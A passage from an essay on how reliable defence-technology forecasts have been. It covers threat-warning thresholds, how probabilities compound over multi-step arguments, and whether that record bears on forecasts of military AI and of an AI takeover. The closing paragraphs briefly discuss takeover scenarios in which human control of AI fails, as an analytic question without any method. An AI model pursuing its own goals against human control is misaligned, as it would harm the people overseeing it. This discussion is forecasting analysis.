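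Warnings about rivals differ from predictions because missing a real threat is far worse for an agency than raising a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the agency should warn whenever the probability of a threat exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Most warnings near that threshold will be false, but issuing them is still sensible as long as nobody reads them as predictions.

Analysts may overstate threats even when they judge honestly. Friedman gave half of a group of officials a statement, such as that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and gave the other half its opposite. The average probabilities the two halves gave should have added up to about 100 per cent, but they added up to 110. The officials were therefore too ready to believe whichever statement they read, and people who write about threats mostly read statements that a threat exists.

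Defence forecasts did not always expect too much too soon. Analysts underestimated Soviet ICBMs for most of the 1960s. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters of technology in general were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This suggests that defence incentives cause much of the bias, although the same study found that forecasts from government documents succeeded about as often as others. The CIA's review of its own forecasts is better evidence of a bias, because the developments it covered mostly arrived later than forecast.

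### What long arguments cost

Each added step in an argument makes the whole argument less likely to be true, even if the forecaster is unbiased. Suppose the chance that a device will exist is 0.76, which is Kott and Perconti's average score treated as a probability. Suppose also that the claims about performance, rivals' response and deterrence each have a 0.7 chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.76 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.26.

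Better forecasts of technology can't make such an argument probable. If the device were certain to exist, the combined probability would rise only to 0.34. Leaving the device at 0.76 and raising each of the three later figures to 0.8 would bring it to 0.39. Analysts spend much of their effort on when a device will arrive, but they would gain more from studying how it performs and how rivals behave.

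Multiplying the steps of a single scenario can also mislead in the other direction, by understating the chance of an outcome that could happen in several ways. Suppose the same device could weaken deterrence by three routes, each with a 0.343 chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) of working once the device exists. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.657³, or about 0.72. Multiplying that by the 0.76 chance that the device exists gives 0.54, about twice the figure for a single route.

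In practice, the routes to an outcome are seldom independent, because a weapon that performs badly makes most of the routes involving it less plausible at once. The fair test is to ask forecasters for the probability of the outcome from any cause, then for the probability of each route, and to have them explain any mismatch.

### Does the record apply to AI?

There are good reasons to expect the same errors again. Some of the same institutions, especially RAND, are making the forecasts, and they face similar incentives. Companies and defence start-ups raise money by promising that AI will transform war, and organisations that warn about AI raise money through those warnings. Officials' language has also changed little. Lin quotes a US Army general who in 2024 compared the present moment to the nuclear arms race and perhaps to the Industrial Revolution. Around 1995, officials made similar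 comparisons about precision weapons.

AI systems in military use have also had both successes and failures. Lin describes software that helps satellites spot missile launches and a system that predicts breakdowns on more than 3,000 aircraft. In a test reported in 2021, an algorithm trained to recognise a single missile seen at an angle had to find several missiles from almost directly above. It was right about 25 per cent of the time, though its confidence score was 90 per cent. Today's models are far more capable, but battlefield conditions can still differ from those in a developer's test, which was also a problem for missile defence.

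The arguments that better AI will lead to a takeover also have many steps, and only the first, that AI becomes capable enough, has much of a record behind it.

The strongest argument on the other side is that AI is an information technology. Albright's judges, Kott and Perconti's scientists, and Fye and colleagues all found that forecasts about computing did best. AI also has the steady, measurable trends that Albright thought made computing predictable. Lin gives reason to expect faster change than with rail guns, because engineers can alter software without building new hardware and physics limits it less. Unlike missiles, AI also now helps to develop its successors.

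Forecasters' recent mistakes also differ from their older ones, because they have mostly underestimated AI rather than overestimated it. Anyone who discounted every AI forecast over the past two years because of the missile gap or the rail gun would have predicted badly.

Much of this disagreement disappears once forecasts of technology are separated from forecasts of how people will use it. Forecasts about information technology have been more accurate than others in predicting what devices will exist and roughly when, but not in predicting what people will do with them. Recent underestimates of AI also mostly concern what will exist and when. O'Hanlon correctly forecast the progress of computers but missed how exposed they would leave armed forces. Forecasters of cyber war, the closest precedent, were right about the tools but wrongly predicted a digital Pearl Harbor. *AI 2027* was much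 more accurate about capabilities than about the Chinese government. The record therefore supports taking forecast dates for AI capabilities seriously and being far more doubtful about detailed predictions of how governments will react.

The record of past forecasts offers almost no evidence about whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own, because no earlier weapon could. It also cannot show how often warnings of extinction come true, since nobody would survive to record an extinction. Smaller disasters would appear in the record, and the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is some evidence against the gloomiest Cold War forecasts. But those forecasts were about how frightened governments would behave with weapons they controlled, whereas forecasts of an AI takeover assume that this control fails. The closest precedents for that failure are accidents and false alarms in nuclear forces,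 which few think tanks tried to forecast.
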